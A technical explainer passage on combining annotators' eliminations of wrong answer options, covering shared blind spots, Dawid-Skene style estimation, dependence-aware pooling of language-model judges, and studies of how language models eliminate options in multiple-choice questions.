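Pelc also describes a version in which only "no" can be false, which matches annotators who sometimes reject the true answer but never confirm a wrong one. If one false answer is allowed and the number of options is a power of two, this restriction saves only one or two questions. If the number of false answers can grow with the number of questions, no strategy can guarantee identifying the correct option among five or more when a third of the answers may be false. If all the questions have to be fixed in advance, the limit is a quarter for large numbers of options.

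In practice, nobody can guarantee a limit on the number of false answers. If the collector assumes that at most one of the five annotators in the earlier example rejects the true answer, the assumption is wrong for 2.3 percent of items.

### A blind spot that every annotator shares

The calculations so far assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all of them reject the true answer on 3 percent of items, such as unusual heart attacks, and make independent mistakes on about 2 percent of the rest. Each annotator's miss rate is still 5 percent, but a majority of five now loses the true answer on 3.01 percent of items instead of 0.1 percent. A majority of a hundred would still lose it on 3 percent, and so would a rule that requires unanimity, because every annotator rejects the true answer on those items.

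In general, if all annotators share a blind spot on a share f of the items, the true answer is lost on

f + (1 − f) × (the share lost on the other items).

More votes can shrink only the second term. In this example, intersection loses 13 percent of true answers instead of the earlier 23, because several of the wrong eliminations fall on the same item. It is still much worse than the majority rule.

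Voting can fail even when a blind spot is only partial. For the small fishing boats in the earlier example, only 30 percent of the eliminations were wrong, but with enough votes "ship" is almost certain to receive the most. Giving each worker a fresh draw of four options, as in CLImage, does not prevent this. If every worker ruled out the true class of a photograph whenever it appeared, that class would receive 40 percent of the eliminations and each other class less than 7 percent.

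The Marquis de Condorcet's *jury theorem* (1785), the best-known argument for large groups, also depends on independence. Under the theorem, if voters choose between two answers independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting is not enough to make votes independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and methods. When the shared evidence is misleading, most voters are probably wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

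Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, discusses how much shared influence approval voting can tolerate. In this model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently. Let Δ be the margin by which independent voters approve the true answer more often than any wrong one. If the leader rejects the true answer and approves a wrong one, the true answer keeps an expected lead of (1 − π)Δ − π. This is positive only if

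π < Δ/(1 + Δ).

Below that limit, the chance of a correct result approaches 100 percent as the group grows. But even moderate influence considerably lowers the minimum chance that can be guaranteed for a given group size. In Karge's example, 100 voters choose among five options with a margin of 0.3, and a tenth of the votes follow a leader who approves the true answer half the time. The guaranteed minimum is then 48 percent, compared with 96 percent if nobody follows the leader.

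In the example with five annotators, who reject wrong options 70 percent of the time and the true answer 5 percent of the time, the margin is 0.65 and the limit on copying is 39 percent. With single eliminations, the margin is (1 − Kη)/(K − 1), which is only 0.067 at the CLCIFAR10 error rate, so the guarantee fails if more than about 6 percent of the votes copy the same leader. Single eliminations are therefore much more vulnerable to shared mistakes than yes-or-no judgments of every option.

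### Does it help to mix backgrounds?

Recruiting people with different training is the natural remedy for shared blind spots. Suppose two groups of five annotators each have a blind spot on 3 percent of items, unrelated to the other group's, and a 5 percent miss rate elsewhere. A majority vote of all ten removes the true answer on about 1.4 percent of items, because when one group's blind spot produces five wrong rejections, one more from the other group makes a majority. If the collector removes an option only when a majority of each group rejects it, the loss falls to about 0.1 percent, but a wrong option survives 30 percent of the time instead of 15.

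This works only if the groups have different blind spots. Most of the evidence comes from AI models that judge texts, and it is discouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Some of these items were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer could be defensible, but the pattern was similar in a task with clear answers.

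Kohli measures the loss with the *effective number of votes*,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. Models from different companies had nearly as many errors in common as models from the same company, and using only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. People did better. Panels drawn from the human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, although this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

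Newer models are more accurate but share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. Choosing one answer eliminated the other, so every error was also a wrong elimination. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and their three votes together were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

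Mixing strong and weak models did reduce the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made mostly different mistakes. The effect on accuracy was less clear:

| Judges | Effective votes, general test | Majority correct, general test | Majority correct, safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
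| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Six leading and five small models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The mixed group scored highest on the safety test, but the three strongest models did better alone on the general test. Adding judges with different weaknesses helps only if they are accurate enough that their mistakes do not cancel the benefit.

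A collector therefore has to check on gold items whether the groups miss different answers, because an average correlation is not enough to show this. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. In those cases, it helped to trust decisions that had support from outside that group of judges. But when they used a small set of checked examples to choose the best voting rule for eight new collections of factual claims, they chose plain majority voting every time.

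## Combining eliminations with a probabilistic model of the annotators

A probabilistic model weighs each rejection by how often that annotator is wrong, whereas a simple count gives careless and careful annotators equal influence. The model can estimate these error rates from how often the annotators agree with one another, without needing items with known answers. This works well when annotators make mistakes independently, but if they tend to make the same mistakes, the model overestimates their accuracy and assigns too high a probability to the wrong answer.

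### Evidence instead of exclusion

Suppose that an annotator rejects the true answer with probability β, the miss rate, and each wrong option with probability s. A rejection then multiplies an option's odds, compared with any other option, by

β/s,

and an acceptance multiplies them by

(1 − β)/(1 − s).

A rejection by a good annotator greatly lowers the odds, but other annotators can raise them again. Intersection is the special case where β is zero, so a single rejection multiplies the odds by zero.

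In the following example, the patient has heart disease and three annotators judge four possible diagnoses. The careful annotator has β = 2% and s = 80%, the average one has β = 10% and s = 60%, and the careless one has β = 40% and s = 50%.

| Diagnosis | Careful | Average | Careless | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (true) | keeps, × 4.9 | keeps, × 2.25 | rejects, × 0.8 | 8.82 | 89% |
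| Lung | rejects, × 0.025 | keeps, × 2.25 | keeps, × 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Stomach | rejects, × 0.025 | rejects, × 0.17 | keeps, × 1.2 | 0.005 | 0.05% |
| Muscle | keeps, × 4.9 | rejects, × 0.17 | keeps, × 1.2 | 0.98 | 10% |

If the four diagnoses are equally likely beforehand, dividing each product by the sum of all four gives the probabilities. Intersection would leave no candidates, and counting rejections would tie heart, lung and muscle. Under the model, the heart has the highest probability because the careless annotator's rejection is weak evidence.

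But the collector has to know which annotator is careless. If the collector assigned both annotators the careful one's rates, muscle would lead with 87.5 percent and the heart would have 6 percent.

A single elimination likewise lowers the eliminated option's log-odds by log((1 − η)/((K − 1)η)), where η is the annotator's elimination error rate. With ten options, this reduction is 2.4 for an annotator who is wrong 1 percent of the time, 1.0 at the CLCIFAR10 rate of 3.93 percent and 0.25 at 8 percent, which is only slightly better than chance. One elimination at the 1 percent error rate therefore counts about as much as ten at the 8 percent rate.

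### Estimating answers and error rates together

Medical records pose the same problem when observers record different findings for a patient whose true condition is unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from such records. Their model assumes that annotators' responses are independent given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification that has proved very useful.

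For eliminations, let π(k) be the share of items whose true answer is k, and let Tₐ be annotator a's transition matrix. If annotator a eliminates option cₐ, the probability of all the eliminations for one item is

sum over options k of π(k) × (product over annotators a of Tₐ(k, cₐ)).

Multiplying this over all items gives the likelihood, and the best estimates are the values of π and the matrices that make it as large as possible. If annotators may strike out any number of options, the probability of the whole set replaces Tₐ(k, cₐ). For an annotator who strikes out v options, it is

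β × sᵛ⁻¹ × (1 − s)ᴷ⁻ᵛ if the true answer is among them, and

(1 − β) × sᵛ × (1 − s)ᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵛ if it is not.

The *expectation-maximisation* algorithm, or EM, finds the estimates in steps:

1. Give every option of every item a starting probability, for example in proportion to the number of annotators who kept it.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates as if these probabilities were correct. The miss rate β is the average probability that the true answer is among the options the annotator struck out. The rate s is the expected number of wrong options struck out, divided by the K − 1 wrong options per item.
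3. Recalculate the probabilities of the options from the new error rates, using the odds update, and set π to their averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the example above, the careless annotator struck out the heart, which had an 89 percent probability of being correct, so step 2 adds 0.89 of a miss to that annotator's total. The average annotator gets 0.10 of a miss and the careful one 0.007. Over many items, these fractions separate good annotators from bad ones.

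Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. Researchers therefore run it from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

### What agreement can reveal

Without an answer key, the error rates have to come from how often annotators agree. Suppose each annotator eliminates one option, with independent errors and evenly spread valid eliminations. Let d = 1/K − η be the margin by which an annotator's error rate is below chance. Two annotators then eliminate the same option with probability

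1/K + K/(K − 1) × d₁ × d₂.

Annotators who avoid the true answer choose among fewer options, so two of them rule out the same label slightly more often than chance. At the CLCIFAR10 error rate, they would do so for 10.4 percent of photographs instead of 10. An annotator's margin is the distance between their error rate and the 10 percent expected from random choice. The rate at which two annotators agree gives only the product of their margins, but three annotators give three products, which is enough to calculate the size of each margin.

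Measuring such a small excess takes many labels. With three eliminations for each of 50,000 photographs and a common error rate, the standard error of η would be about 0.6 percentage points. An audit of about 1,100 gold items would be equally precise.

Agreement between pairs of annotators also does not determine the sign of the margins, because their products stay the same if every margin changes sign. An error rate of 3.9 percent, for example, produces the same pairwise agreement as one of 16.1 percent, which is as far above the chance threshold as 3.9 percent is below it. If the margins are negative, the option that annotators eliminate most often is the most likely answer.

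With two options, no amount of data can distinguish the two solutions. With more options, the solutions differ in how often three annotators agree, but the 50,000 photographs would favour the right solution only about 70 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent would take about 440,000 photographs, and halving the margin would multiply the number needed by 64. By contrast, about 70 gold items are enough to distinguish an error rate of 3.9 percent from one of 16.1 percent.

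Collectors can rule out the reversed solution by assuming that annotators do better than chance. This assumption is reasonable given the human error rates measured so far, but it reverses the answers if the true error rate is above 1/K.

Agreement is much more informative when annotators judge every option. With four options, a miss rate of 5 percent and an s of 70 percent, two annotators both reject a given option 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent if their judgments were unrelated. About 100 items are enough to detect this difference. The reversed solution is also easy to spot, because it would require three correct answers and one wrong one.

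Yu, Ding and Bach (2021), in *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers*, proved a more general condition for annotators who name sets of candidates. When it holds, their error rates can be recovered from their answers alone, except in rare special cases and apart from swaps of the class names. The condition requires three separate groups of annotators. In two of the groups, for every class, the members must be able to give candidate sets that have only that class in common. If each annotator eliminates one of K options, this requires 2K − 1 annotators, or 7 for four options and 19 for ten. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer annotators may be enough.

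Shared habits can also produce agreement. If all workers tend to rule out "airplane", they will often agree whether or not they recognise the photograph. A full transition matrix for each annotator can separate habit from skill, but with ten classes it requires estimating 90 numbers per person.

### Blank answers, hard items and specialists

An annotator who strikes out nothing favors no option over another, so the probabilities don't change. A "not sure" button can be more informative. If a cardiologist presses it for 20 percent of heart patients and 5 percent of other patients, each press multiplies the odds of heart disease by four. Yu and colleagues' model would leave the odds unchanged because it assumes that each annotator abstains at a fixed rate, whatever the true answer.

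Allouche and colleagues derive the steeper weights they give to short lists of approved options from an estimate of each annotator's skill on a single item. If an annotator judges each of K options correctly with the same probability p, the expected number of options kept is (K − 1) − (K − 2)p. Solving for p gives an estimate of 75 percent for someone who keeps two of six options. The estimate doesn't require gold items or other annotators, but overconfidence can make it too high.

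Because some items are harder for everyone, the GLAD model from *Whose Vote Should Count More* estimates the difficulty of each image together with the skill of each annotator. It did better than majority voting on both simulated and real labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that GLAD needs only one number per annotator and one per item but, unlike Dawid and Skene's model, cannot describe annotators who mistake one class for another but not the reverse. GLAD also assumes that the hardest items reduce a skilled annotator to guessing, whereas skilled annotators do worse than guessing on a blind spot.

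The model needs a separate miss rate for each specialist on each class, since a cardiologist may be excellent at recognizing heart disease and poor at recognizing lung disease. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, each field has only one expert, so no one else judges the same option and could reveal that expert's errors. A second expert in each field would solve this. Suppose two cardiologists never confirm a wrong diagnosis, and the first confirms heart disease in 90 patients, of whom the second confirms it in 81. If their errors are independent, the second has a miss rate of about 9/90, or 10 percent.

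But suppose there are 100 heart patients, and both cardiologists miss the same ten, who have unusual symptoms. They confirm the same 90 patients, and the calculation gives both a miss rate of zero.

### Tests on candidate sets

Simulations favor the model because the simulated annotators make independent mistakes. *Candidate Labeling for Crowd Learning* (Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez, 2018) compared annotators who gave a set of candidate classes with annotators who named one class. Each candidate in a set of n classes counted as 1/n of a vote. In one setting, it took at least ten annotators who named one class to match five who gave sets. Part of this gain comes from the simulation's design, which drew several classes from each annotator's beliefs to build a set but only one for a single label.

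In *Crowd Learning with Candidate Labeling*, the same researchers adapted Dawid and Skene's method to annotators who answer yes or no for every class. They simulated 4 to 10 annotators, up to 400 items and mostly 5 to 20 classes, and ran EM from 30 starting points. The adapted method was usually more accurate than approval voting or the weighted vote. When annotators' skills ranged from random guessing to perfect accuracy, it was as accurate as a calculation that used the true error rates.

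The advantage disappeared when annotators had little skill and there were many classes relative to the number of items. In one setting with 100 items and ten classes, accuracy fell as the algorithm ran, probably because it had to estimate 20 rates for each annotator from so few items. The printed formula for the rate of accepting wrong options divides by K, the number of classes, instead of K − 1, which makes the rate a tenth too low with ten classes.

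Yu and colleagues tested their model on real text and images, with computer programs as the annotators. For example, a program that detects stripes in a photograph leaves "tiger" and "zebra" and eliminates "horse" and "lion". The table compares the model with choosing the class that the most programs kept:

| Task | Counting | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of scientific citations | 73.2% | 71.5% |
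| Types of question | 29.6% | 38.2% |
| News topics | 46.1% | 51.1% |
| Objects in photographs, average of five sets | 47.3% | 59.2% |
| Unfamiliar animals | 47.7% | 68.2% |

The model did better in four of the five comparisons, by 5 to 20 points. Many of the remaining errors in the text tasks were on items where every program had abstained. Programs that detect claws, stripes and other visual features probably differ more in accuracy than people doing the same job, so the model has more to correct.

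### How a shared blind spot passes for skill

Suppose five doctors judge 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have unusual heart attacks. For these 40, four doctors reject "heart" and keep "muscle", while the fifth, who trained elsewhere, does the opposite. For the other 960, each doctor independently rejects the correct answer 2 percent of the time.

| | Real miss rate | Miss rate the model estimates |
|---|---|---|
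| Each of the four doctors | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| The fifth doctor | 1.9% | 5.9% |

The model assumes independent errors, so it gives one mistake by the fifth doctor a much higher probability than the same mistake by all four others. It therefore labels the 40 patients "muscle", counts them as errors by the fifth doctor, and gives less weight to that doctor, who was the only one who was right.

More doctors with the same blind spot make the problem worse. If each doctor rejects wrong options 70 percent of the time, two of them against the fifth give odds of about 380 to 1 for "muscle" over "heart". Four raise the odds to more than five million to one.

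A collector might try to correct such overconfidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds by a constant chosen using items with known answers. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found that this did not fix the confidence of methods based on weighted majority votes. Temperature scaling also cannot change which answer ranks first, so "muscle" would still rank first.

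### Pooling language models

Dawid and Skene's model, GLAD and MACE all estimate annotators' competence and assume that annotators' errors are independent. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models violate this assumption.

Kohli compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting on the judgments of nine language models. Dawid and Skene's method was 1.3 points worse on one test of how sentences relate, 0.8 points better on another, and within 0.1 points on the other two tests. Weighting the models by their known accuracies hardly helped either. On the first test, removing one model raised accuracy in six of the nine cases, probably because the others made many of the same mistakes.

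Researchers disagree about which method to use. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) pools eleven language models by plain majority vote. It cites earlier studies in which voting did better than Dawid and Skene's method or GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, because the more complex methods fitted noise. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends Dawid and Skene's method and GLAD when models often disagree or seem to have systematic biases.

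Both can be right, since estimating annotators' skill helps most when it varies widely. But disagreement alone doesn't show who is skilled. In the example of the five doctors, the one who disagreed was the only one who recognised unusual heart attacks.

### Modelling the dependence

A model can also account for annotators agreeing for reasons other than the truth. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a number for each pair of annotators, which is positive if the two tend to vote "yes" together even after taking the true answer into account. If these numbers are the same whatever the true answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights adjusted for this tendency. If the numbers depend on the true answer, then which annotators agree with each other is also evidence about that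 answer.

In their example, three AI judges answer yes or no, and the first and third usually agree. On one item, the first votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". A calculation that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes the judges err independently gives "yes" a probability of 96.8 percent. The real probability is 3.8 percent, because the first and third judges hardly ever split this way when the answer is "yes".

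That pattern occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all possible patterns, their figures imply that the independence rule is wrong 16.2 percent of the time and the best rule 13.8 percent. But Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that the gap can persist even with infinitely many judges who are each better than chance, when the judges sometimes shift toward the wrong answer together.

They then pooled six language models on three tasks with yes-or-no answers, fitting every method except the plain vote to 1,000 to 3,000 items without using the true answers:

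| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Dependence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxic comments | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Correct summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Estimating each judge's skill added 1 to 3 points to the plain vote, and modelling the dependence added another 7 or 8. Because these tasks have only two possible answers, the results apply directly to eliminations with K = 2. Nobody seems to have tested such a model on eliminations with more options.

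Instead of a number for each pair, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use a few hidden factors that influence many judges at once. One factor stands for the quality of the answer, and the others for distractions such as its length. They pooled 11 to 20 small language models on six collections:

| Collection | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 51.7% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
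| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Better of two answers | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
| Safer of two answers | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| SHP preferences | 62.6% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Summary preferences | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid and Skene's method did better than majority voting on three collections and worse on three. On two of the collections where it did worse, it scored only about 5 points above guessing, while majority voting reached 70 percent. This is probably because the method treated some habit the judges shared as a sign of skill.

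The table shows the version of CARE designed for yes-or-no judgments and preferences. Another version did worse than majority voting on three of the collections, including SHP, where it reached 54.3 percent. CARE also has to identify which hidden factor is quality, and by default it picks the strongest one that the judges share. This is the wrong factor if a blind spot influences the judges more than quality does. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples in such cases.

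*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) takes a simpler approach, using correlations between the models' answers to improve on the majority vote. Its methods did better than voting in every test, including one on maternal health data. Balasubramanian and colleagues object that its guarantees still assume the models' answers are independent given the true answer, and that measuring the correlations accurately takes many items.

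### What a few gold items can add

Gold items are easy to include in EM, because the collector can fix their true answers and let the algorithm estimate the rest. They matter most when there are too few annotators to estimate their skill from agreement. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) pooled labels from only two language models, so it took its starting error rates from 400 human-labelled examples and assumed beforehand that the models were more often right than wrong.

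A random sample of gold items does little to correct a rare blind spot. A sample of 50 of the 1,000 patients would include only about two with an unusual heart attack. Those two would add two misses to each of the four doctors' records, far too few to change the answers for the other 38 such patients.

The collector can learn more by checking patients on whom one doctor disagrees with all the others. Once the collector finds a pattern, they can make "heart attack with unusual symptoms" a separate class with its own miss rates. If the four doctors always reject "heart" for such patients, each of their rejections multiplies the odds of an unusual heart attack by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, instead of nearly ruling it out. The fifth doctor's judgment then counts for much more. If all five doctors rejected "heart" for these patients, the collector would have no disagreement to check, and no model of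 the doctors' answers could recover the correct diagnosis.

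## Language models that rule out the correct option

A language model can answer a multiple-choice question by choosing an option directly or by first eliminating the options that seem wrong. Researchers have had models eliminate options by score, by option letter, and by written reasoning, and the risk of eliminating the correct option depends heavily on the method.

### Elimination by scores

*PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023), short for "process of elimination", has a language model score each answer option, and a program replaces every option that scores below average with a placeholder. The model then scores the remaining options again, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer.

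They tested elimination with FLAN-T5-XL, a small language model, on eight tasks with 100 questions each. It did better than direct choice on five tasks and about as well on the other three. It raised accuracy by 7 to 19 points on four further tasks that required logic, but lowered it by 2 to 6 points on four that relied on commonsense or social knowledge.

Ma and Du also tried removing only the lowest-scoring option. The model discarded the correct option in 8.1 percent of questions, but its final accuracy was still 68.7 percent, compared with an average of 61.4 percent for direct choice on the same tasks.

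The first pass discards the correct option only on questions that direct choice would also get wrong, because both methods start from the same scores. Direct choice picks the highest-scoring option, and the first pass removes only the lowest-scoring option or those that score below average. Accuracy can still fall below that of direct choice if the second pass ranks the remaining options differently.

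This protection disappears when one model eliminates options and another chooses the answer. When FLAN-T5-XL eliminated options for ChatGPT, accuracy rose on five of the eight tasks but fell from 79.6 to 66.8 percent on questions about combinations of concepts. FLAN-T5-XL had probably removed some correct options that ChatGPT would have chosen.

### Elimination by option letters

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, used the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and so on. Their method has four steps:

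1. Show the model the question with lettered options and read the probability of each letter.
2. Divide each probability by the model's general preference for that letter, estimated from a few extra questions.
3. Remove every option whose log-probability is below average, and reletter the rest.
4. Ask again and take the most probable letter.

Another version removes only the least probable option and repeats until one remains. The table shows average accuracy for six models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with 1,000 questions per task. Direct choice here includes the correction for letter preferences.

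| Task | Options | Direct choice | Below-average options removed | One option removed at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time expressions in dialogues | 3 | 84.4% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 69.6% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| Proverbs that fit a story | 10 | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 10 | 46.3% | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Elimination helped least when there were only three options. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the models discarded the correct option. They point out that removing below-average options cannot remove a correct answer that the model would have chosen directly, for the same reason as in Ma and Du's method. Removing one option at a time can do so, because the model recalculates the probabilities in every round and may later remove the option it first ranked highest.

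Deleting options also worked better than replacing them with placeholders. For Qwen2.5-14B on the academic questions, accuracy was 53.6 percent with deletion and 48.2 percent with placeholders. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models still assign some probability to the letters of the hidden options.

### Elimination by written reasoning

Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, asked models to name an incorrect option and explain why it was wrong. They tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon, which are now several generations old, on 500 questions from each of four commonsense and science datasets. They cut every question to two options, so naming the wrong one should be equivalent to naming the right one. Each prompt included ten worked examples.

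Elimination did worse than direct choice for every model and collection, with or without written reasoning. The table shows some of the results with reasoning:

| Model | CommonsenseQA, choosing | CommonsenseQA, eliminating | ARC science, choosing | ARC science, eliminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 86.8% | 42.1% | 83.2% | 57.9% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 91.6% | 80.8% | 93.8% | 87.8% |
| Falcon 180B | 92.6% | 78.6% | 91.2% | 82.2% |
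| GPT-3.5 | 93.7% | 85.3% | 94.8% | 85.5% |

When a question has two options, every failed elimination rules out the correct answer, so GPT-3.5 did this in about 15 percent of these questions. LLaMA-2 13B did it in 58 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions, which is more often than chance. It seems to have often answered "which is correct?" instead of following the instruction to pick the incorrect option. The gap in accuracy between choosing and eliminating was generally smaller for larger models. Without written reasoning, Falcon 180B did almost as well on CommonsenseQA by eliminating (91.2 percent) as by choosing (92.4 percent).

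The two strategies also disagreed more than random variation could explain. With written reasoning on CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 97.6 percent of the time when it chose twice and 93.3 percent when it eliminated twice, but choosing and eliminating agreed on only 86.0 percent of questions. In every case except LLaMA-2 70B on CommonsenseQA without reasoning, the two strategies agreed with each other less often than either agreed with itself.

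Balepur, Palta and Rudinger then read 50 explanations from failed eliminations by the three largest models. In most of them, either the reasoning was wrong or the explanation supported the option that the model then called incorrect. In one case of wrong reasoning, the question was which substance retains the most solar energy, and the model ruled out sand because sand conducts heat poorly. In a case of the second kind, the question was which biomolecule has no carbon-nitrogen bond. The model correctly wrote that carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, but then gave "carbohydrate" as the incorrect answer.

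Less common failures included restating an option without giving a reason and referring to something not in the question. A few questions were unsuitable or faulty. For example, one asked what the body does during physical competition and counted "sweat" as correct but "releases heat" as wrong, although both are true.

### How the losses add up

When one model eliminates options one at a time, the risk of losing the correct option accumulates, as it does when the sets of options kept by several annotators are intersected. If each elimination has a 5 percent chance of removing the correct option, that option survives three eliminations 86 percent of the time. On a four-option question, this is also the final accuracy, because only one option is left. With ten options and nine eliminations, accuracy falls to 63 percent. To keep the correct option through nine eliminations 95 percent of the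 time, the error rate per elimination would have to be about 0.6 percent.

Real error rates do not stay constant. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger had LLaMA-2 70B eliminate options one at a time from five-option CommonsenseQA questions, without written reasoning. They also tested how well the model chose among the remaining options at each stage:

| Options eliminated | Correct option still present | Accuracy if the model then chooses | Accuracy when the correct option is still present |
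|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 94.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 90.2% | 77.8% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 78.8% | 70.6% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 63.6% | 63.6% | – |

In the four eliminations, the model dropped the correct option in 5.8, 4.2, 12.6 and 19.3 percent of the questions that still had it. If the rate had stayed at 5.8 percent, the correct option would have survived all four eliminations in 79 percent of questions instead of 64 percent. The rate probably rose because the model removed the obviously wrong options first and then had to decide between plausible ones.

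### When elimination pays

Elimination helps only if the gain from having fewer wrong options exceeds the loss of correct ones. If the correct option survives with probability S, direct choice has accuracy a, and the model has accuracy b on the questions where the correct option survives, elimination pays when

S × b > a.

In the table above, S is 94.2 percent after one elimination and a is 81.4 percent, so b would have to exceed 86.4 percent, but it was only 83.0 percent. In Ma and Du's experiment with the lowest-scoring option, b had to exceed 66.8 percent and was about 75 percent.

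The questions that lose their correct option are probably harder than average, so the model would have been more accurate on the remaining ones even with all their options. A rise in b therefore does not prove that fewer options made the questions easier. For LLaMA-2 70B, this selection effect could account for the entire rise from 81.4 to 83.0 percent.

Elimination is therefore most promising when there are many options and some are clearly wrong, as in the arithmetic task. Stopping early is also safer because the last eliminations are the riskiest.

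### What newer models do

The large gap found in 2023 did not appear in two small later models, Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked each model either for the correct option or for the incorrect ones. Accuracy on the two tasks differed by less than three points on both question sets, and on one set GLM-4-9B was more accurate when asked for the incorrect options.

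The models still got different questions right with each wording. Qwen-2.5-7B had about 65 percent accuracy with each wording on a general test. Of the questions it got right with at least one wording, it got 75 percent right with both. These figures imply that it answered about 18 percent of all questions correctly with only one of the wordings.

Gao and colleagues also added a meaningless token to the end of each prompt and recorded the model's internal activity at that position. Activity in the middle layers differed clearly between the two wordings, and copying it from one prompt to the other changed some answers and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Each wording therefore seems to bring out some information that the other does not.

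Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often eliminate options without being told to. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 eliminated options in their reasoning, both when they were given the question and when they were given only the options. One model ruled out an option because spiders do not eat grass and rabbits do not eat mice. In the options-only test, elimination was not significantly more common in successful answers than in failed ones.

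Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but these texts passed several checks. In one check, GPT-5 identified the chosen option from the reasoning alone more than 90 percent of the time. A reasoning model also has an advantage over the 2023 procedure because it can return to an option it dismissed earlier in the same text.

The broadest recent test is *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which gave 31 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 3,000 questions from three benchmarks. The models had to list every option they thought was wrong. The study also checked whether each list included the answer the model had chosen when asked the question directly. Within a model family, larger models and those with reasoning ruled out their own answers less often.

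Scoring the models on elimination instead of accuracy changed their ranking more than rewording the ordinary question did. Some models, such as LLaMA-3.1, tended not to eliminate options. This can raise a model's expected score under one of the scoring rules, which awards the share of wrong options eliminated, or zero if the correct option is also eliminated. On a four-option question, a model that assigns 60 percent probability to one option and 40 percent to another has an expected score of 0.60 if it keeps only the first and 0.67 if it keeps both.

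A perfectly consistent model can still rule out the correct option. If it eliminates every option except the one it would choose if asked directly, it eliminates the correct option whenever that choice is wrong. Its miss rate then equals its error rate on direct questions.

### Why models discard the correct option

Negation causes some of the errors. The question about the carbon-nitrogen bond already contained a "not", and asking for the incorrect option added another. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger found that many of the explanations supporting the wrong side came from such questions. They suspect that training texts explain why an answer is right far more often than why one is wrong.

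Zhu and colleagues tested whether the problem lay only in how researchers extract answers from a model's text. They ended the prompt with "Incorrect Option:" and read the model's probability for each option letter. Accuracy still fell. On the ten-option academic questions, Gemma-3-12B scored 12.3 percent, close to guessing, when it eliminated options one at a time this way, compared with 43.0 percent when it chose an answer directly. Both models in this test were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so chat models may do better.

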